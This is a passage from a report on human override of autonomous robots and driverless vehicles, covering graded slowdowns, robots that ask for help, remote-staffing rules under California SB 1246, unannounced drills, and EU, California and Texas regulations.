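The original warehouse robot can either run normally or make an emergency stop. Negri would add intermediate responses, including slowing to 0.5 m/s within 2 seconds when the robot's sensors deteriorate or it meets something unfamiliar.

There are no field results for this design, but a simple calculation supports it. If someone is standing 1 m in front of the robot, slowing it from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s gives a supervisor 1.9 seconds instead of 0.42 before braking must begin, which is enough time for many people to react if they are paying attention.

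A gentle response also makes it easier to act on a suspicion. Suppose a needless emergency stop costs $100, a needless slowdown costs $1, and either would prevent $10,000 of harm if the danger were real. The stop is worthwhile only when the chance of danger is above about 1 per cent, but the slowdown is worthwhile above about 0.01 per cent. A supervisor can therefore slow the robot at the first odd sign, look more closely and then decide whether to stop it.

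Earlier takeover requests have better experimental support, since drivers given more time take over more calmly, but also more slowly. Slow robots can give plenty of warning. The warehouse robot's lidar has a range of 25 m, which at 2 m/s gives up to 12.5 seconds' notice of a fixed obstacle, but the supervisor gets no extra time if someone steps out from behind a shelf.

### Robots that ask for help

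Researchers have tried to train robots to recognise when they need a person. Hoque and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, describe an influential early method, in which a robot learns a task by imitating a human who sometimes takes over. The robot requests help for either of two reasons:

- **The situation is new.** The robot has several versions of its control software, each trained slightly differently. If they disagree about what to do, the robot has probably not seen anything similar.
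- **The situation is risky.** A separate program estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from where it is, and that chance has become too low.

The designer chooses roughly how often the robot may request human help, and the method sets its thresholds accordingly. The robot resumes control once its chosen actions match the human's and the estimated risk has fallen.

Ten volunteers each supervised three simulated robots while playing a memory game. ThriftyDAgger improved the volunteers' performance at the game by 58 per cent and the robots' performance by 80 per cent compared with the next-best method. With human help available, the robots completed every test run in both a simulated task and a physical cable-routing task.

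The experiment is good evidence that well-timed requests save attention, but weaker evidence about safety, because it involved only ten people and a missed request only spoiled an attempt at a harmless task. A limit on requests makes more sense in training than in service. Gao and colleagues point out that fewer interventions may reduce costs, but withholding help that a robot needs can undermine safety.

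*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque and colleagues, 2022) later extended the idea to fleets, using 100 simulated robots to compare ways of deciding which robot gets help first. The best method achieved up to 8.8 times as much per unit of human effort as the alternatives. The study also included a physical test with four robot arms and two remote humans.

Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, added a statistical guarantee for robots whose plans come from a language model. The researchers first test the model on situations where they know the right action, and use the results to set a confidence threshold. In operation, the robot keeps every action that passes the threshold and asks a person if more than one remains. The method achieves, on average, a success rate that the designer can choose.

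The guarantee holds only if new situations resemble the examples used for calibration. A robot calibrated in a tidy kitchen may be confidently wrong in a smoke-filled one and so not ask for help. Requests for help are therefore a useful addition to human supervision, but they can't replace a way for people to intervene without being asked.

### Enough people, and something to hold

When a robot asks for help, someone also needs to be free to answer. California's legislature considered setting the number of remote workers in Senate Bill 1246. The bill first required one worker for every three passenger vehicles, and later one for every five, according to a legislative analysis.

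With one remote worker for every five cars, a fleet of 3,000 would need 600 workers instead of the roughly 70 that Waymo had on duty in February 2026. If 800 cars asked for help at once and each answer took 30 seconds, the longest wait for a worker would fall from five and a half minutes to 30 seconds. But on an ordinary day about nine in ten of those workers would have nothing to do, and people supervise poorly when they are idle. Companies could instead train other staff to answer requests in an emergency, if those staff practised often enough to stay competent.

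The final law sets no ratio. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions that the company's own planning identifies. This is the law's weak point, because the company chooses which emergency to plan for. The company must also have enough staff to respond immediately, unless a wider network failure cuts off its cars. That exception would not have covered the San Francisco power cut, because Waymo's cars stayed connected.

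The law's requirements for physical controls changed in a similar way. An early version required an emergency steering wheel in every driverless commercial vehicle so that firefighters could move it by hand. Under the final version, a vehicle without manual controls can rely on remote staff, who must be able to put it in neutral, move it as an official directs or switch it off. This suits vehicles that have no room for a steering wheel, but firefighters then depend on a working network and an available worker. A mechanical brake release would still work without either.

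If remote help isn't enough, the company must immediately send a technician. Earlier drafts of the law first required technicians to arrive within 10 minutes, then within 20 minutes in at least 90 per cent of cases. The final law leaves arrival times to guidelines that the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must adopt by 1 July 2028.

A court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The officer at the 2025 grass fire needed about 30 minutes to move a stranded Waymo, so even that incident might not have led to a fine.

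### Unannounced drills

None of these measures shows whether the people will notice in time. The most direct way to find out is to stage a hazard without telling them.

Some swimming pools have tested their lifeguards without warning. *Lifeguards Watch, But They Don't Always See!* (Brener and Oostman, 2002) reports more than 500 tests at 90 American pools, in which staff put a dummy under water unannounced. The lifeguards took 1 minute 14 seconds on average to notice it, and spotted it within 30 seconds in only 43 per cent of tests. They were trained and doing their normal job, and the dummy was in plain view of anyone looking at the right spot.

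A robot drill could work in much the same way:

1. The tester picks a random time in an ordinary shift and tells none of the supervisors.
2. The robot begins a staged fault, such as creeping towards a soft dummy. A separate automatic stop stands ready in case nobody acts.
3. The clock starts when the hazard begins, even if no alarm sounds.
4. The clock stops when the robot has reached its safe state. If nobody intervened, the drill counts as a failure and stays in the results.

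Drills measure the total override time, which most laboratory experiments capture only in part. They also provide the missing denominator for the failure rate, because the tester knows how many hazards there were. If 20 sites each run one drill a month, they run 240 a year. If people override the robot successfully in all 240, the true failure rate for that kind of hazard is probably below 1.25 per cent.

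Staging a fault in a moving robotaxi would be dangerous, but companies could test their remote workers with recordings. Airport security does something similar, inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of ordinary bags. A company could take 1,000 recorded scenes with known answers, including one of a school bus with its stop arms out, and mix them into its workers' normal requests. If the workers answered wrongly one time in 100, the test would reveal about ten mistakes.

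Regular drills may also keep supervisors alert, because someone who meets a hazard every few weeks has more reason to look for one. However, people may start to dismiss real emergencies as drills. The usual remedy is to require the full response every time and tell people only afterwards whether it was a drill.

### What the rules require

The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | Main requirement for human override |
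|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | A supervisor can monitor and stop an autonomous mobile machine |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk AI system |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Published, generally voluntary | Robot and cell meet stopping and safeguarding requirements |
| California DMV rules | Adopted April 2026, emergency provisions since July | Calls answered in 30 seconds, fleet told to avoid an area within 2 minutes |
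| California Senate Bill 1246 | Signed September 2026, operative July 2028 | Enough remote staff, technicians on site, published data |
| Texas rules | Enforceable since May 2026 | State authorisation and a plan for emergency services |
| US federal limits on remote assistance | None | None |

The EU Machinery Regulation has the most specific requirements for supervising a robot. An autonomous mobile machine must, where relevant, have a "supervisory function" that lets a person remotely stop it, start it or move it to a safe position. The person must be able to see the machine and its working area, directly or through a camera, and must receive an alert when they need to intervene. The machine must not run while the function is inactive. These rules suit a warehouse robot, but road vehicles fall under separate law.

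Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to interpret a high-risk system's output, disregard it, and bring the system to a safe halt. It also warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for sensitive uses such as hiring and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The same deal leaves AI in machinery mainly to machinery law, so Article 14 will probably have little direct effect on factory and warehouse robots. It also doesn't apply directly to driverless cars, which go through vehicle approval.

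ISO 10218:2025 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the whole cell. The second now includes detailed requirements for cells where people work beside robots, including speed and separation monitoring. Its tests can establish how quickly the machine stops, but they can't establish the time a worker takes to reach for the stop button.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces the state's new rules for driverless vehicles. An emergency official can now declare an exclusion zone, and the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. The deadline is for sending the instruction, not for the cars to leave. At 25 mph (40 km/h), a car could drive 1.3 km before the instruction was due. Similarly, the 30-second limit on emergency calls applies only to answering the phone.

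California requires that remote staff be able to immobilise a car, so the car's software can't treat every message from them as advice.

Some of the state rules may face a legal challenge. Inside Global Tech notes that federal law may take precedence over California's requirement for a two-way voice device in each car, because vehicle design is largely a federal matter. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to an earlier version of the bill as rigid mandates that would interfere with the DMV's own rules.

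Texas requires less. Companies have needed state authorisation since 28 May 2026, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. They must certify, among other things, that their vehicles obey traffic law and can reach a minimal risk condition after a failure. They must also file a plan for dealing with emergency services, but TxDMV (2026) lists no deadline for answering a call.

At the federal level, Markey (2026) asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, calling it a possible safeguard that could also create new risks, but proposed no limits on delay, workload or location. In California, Senate Bill 1246 will require remote drivers, but not remote assistants, to be in the United States from July 2028. This distinction is sensible because latency matters mainly for remote driving.

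### Do the rules demand proof?

Most of these rules require a company to provide a means of override and then declare or explain that it is adequate. None requires a timed, unannounced trial of the override with the people who will use it.

California comes closest to asking for evidence before launch. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires most companies to complete 50,000 test miles and submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. They must also describe what staff will do when a car stops or loses its connection. Outside experts may review the safety case, but the description doesn't show how well staff would carry it out. Even 50,000 miles without a failed override would show only that such failures probably happen less than once every 16,700 miles.

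California collects more useful data after launch. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that companies no longer have to report disengagements but must report each "immobilization", a stop in a traffic lane that ends only when a human drives or retrieves the car. Each immobilization report includes the number of minutes before a human moved the car and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle.

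That definition leaves out cars that eventually move off by themselves. In the San Francisco power cut, cars did so in more than 96 per cent of the 1,593 long stops. The new reports would therefore have covered at most about 64 stops and left out the other 1,500 or so, which also held up any drivers behind them.

Police can also issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The notice carries no set penalty. The officer doesn't have to send the DMV a copy, so the state relies on the company to forward notices about its own cars.

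Senate Bill 1246 should produce a better record. From July 2028, companies must report quarterly on how quickly their technicians respond and how they handle fleet-wide failures and requests from emergency officials. The DMV will publish summary figures for each company. If those figures are only averages, they won't show the slow responses, which matter most.
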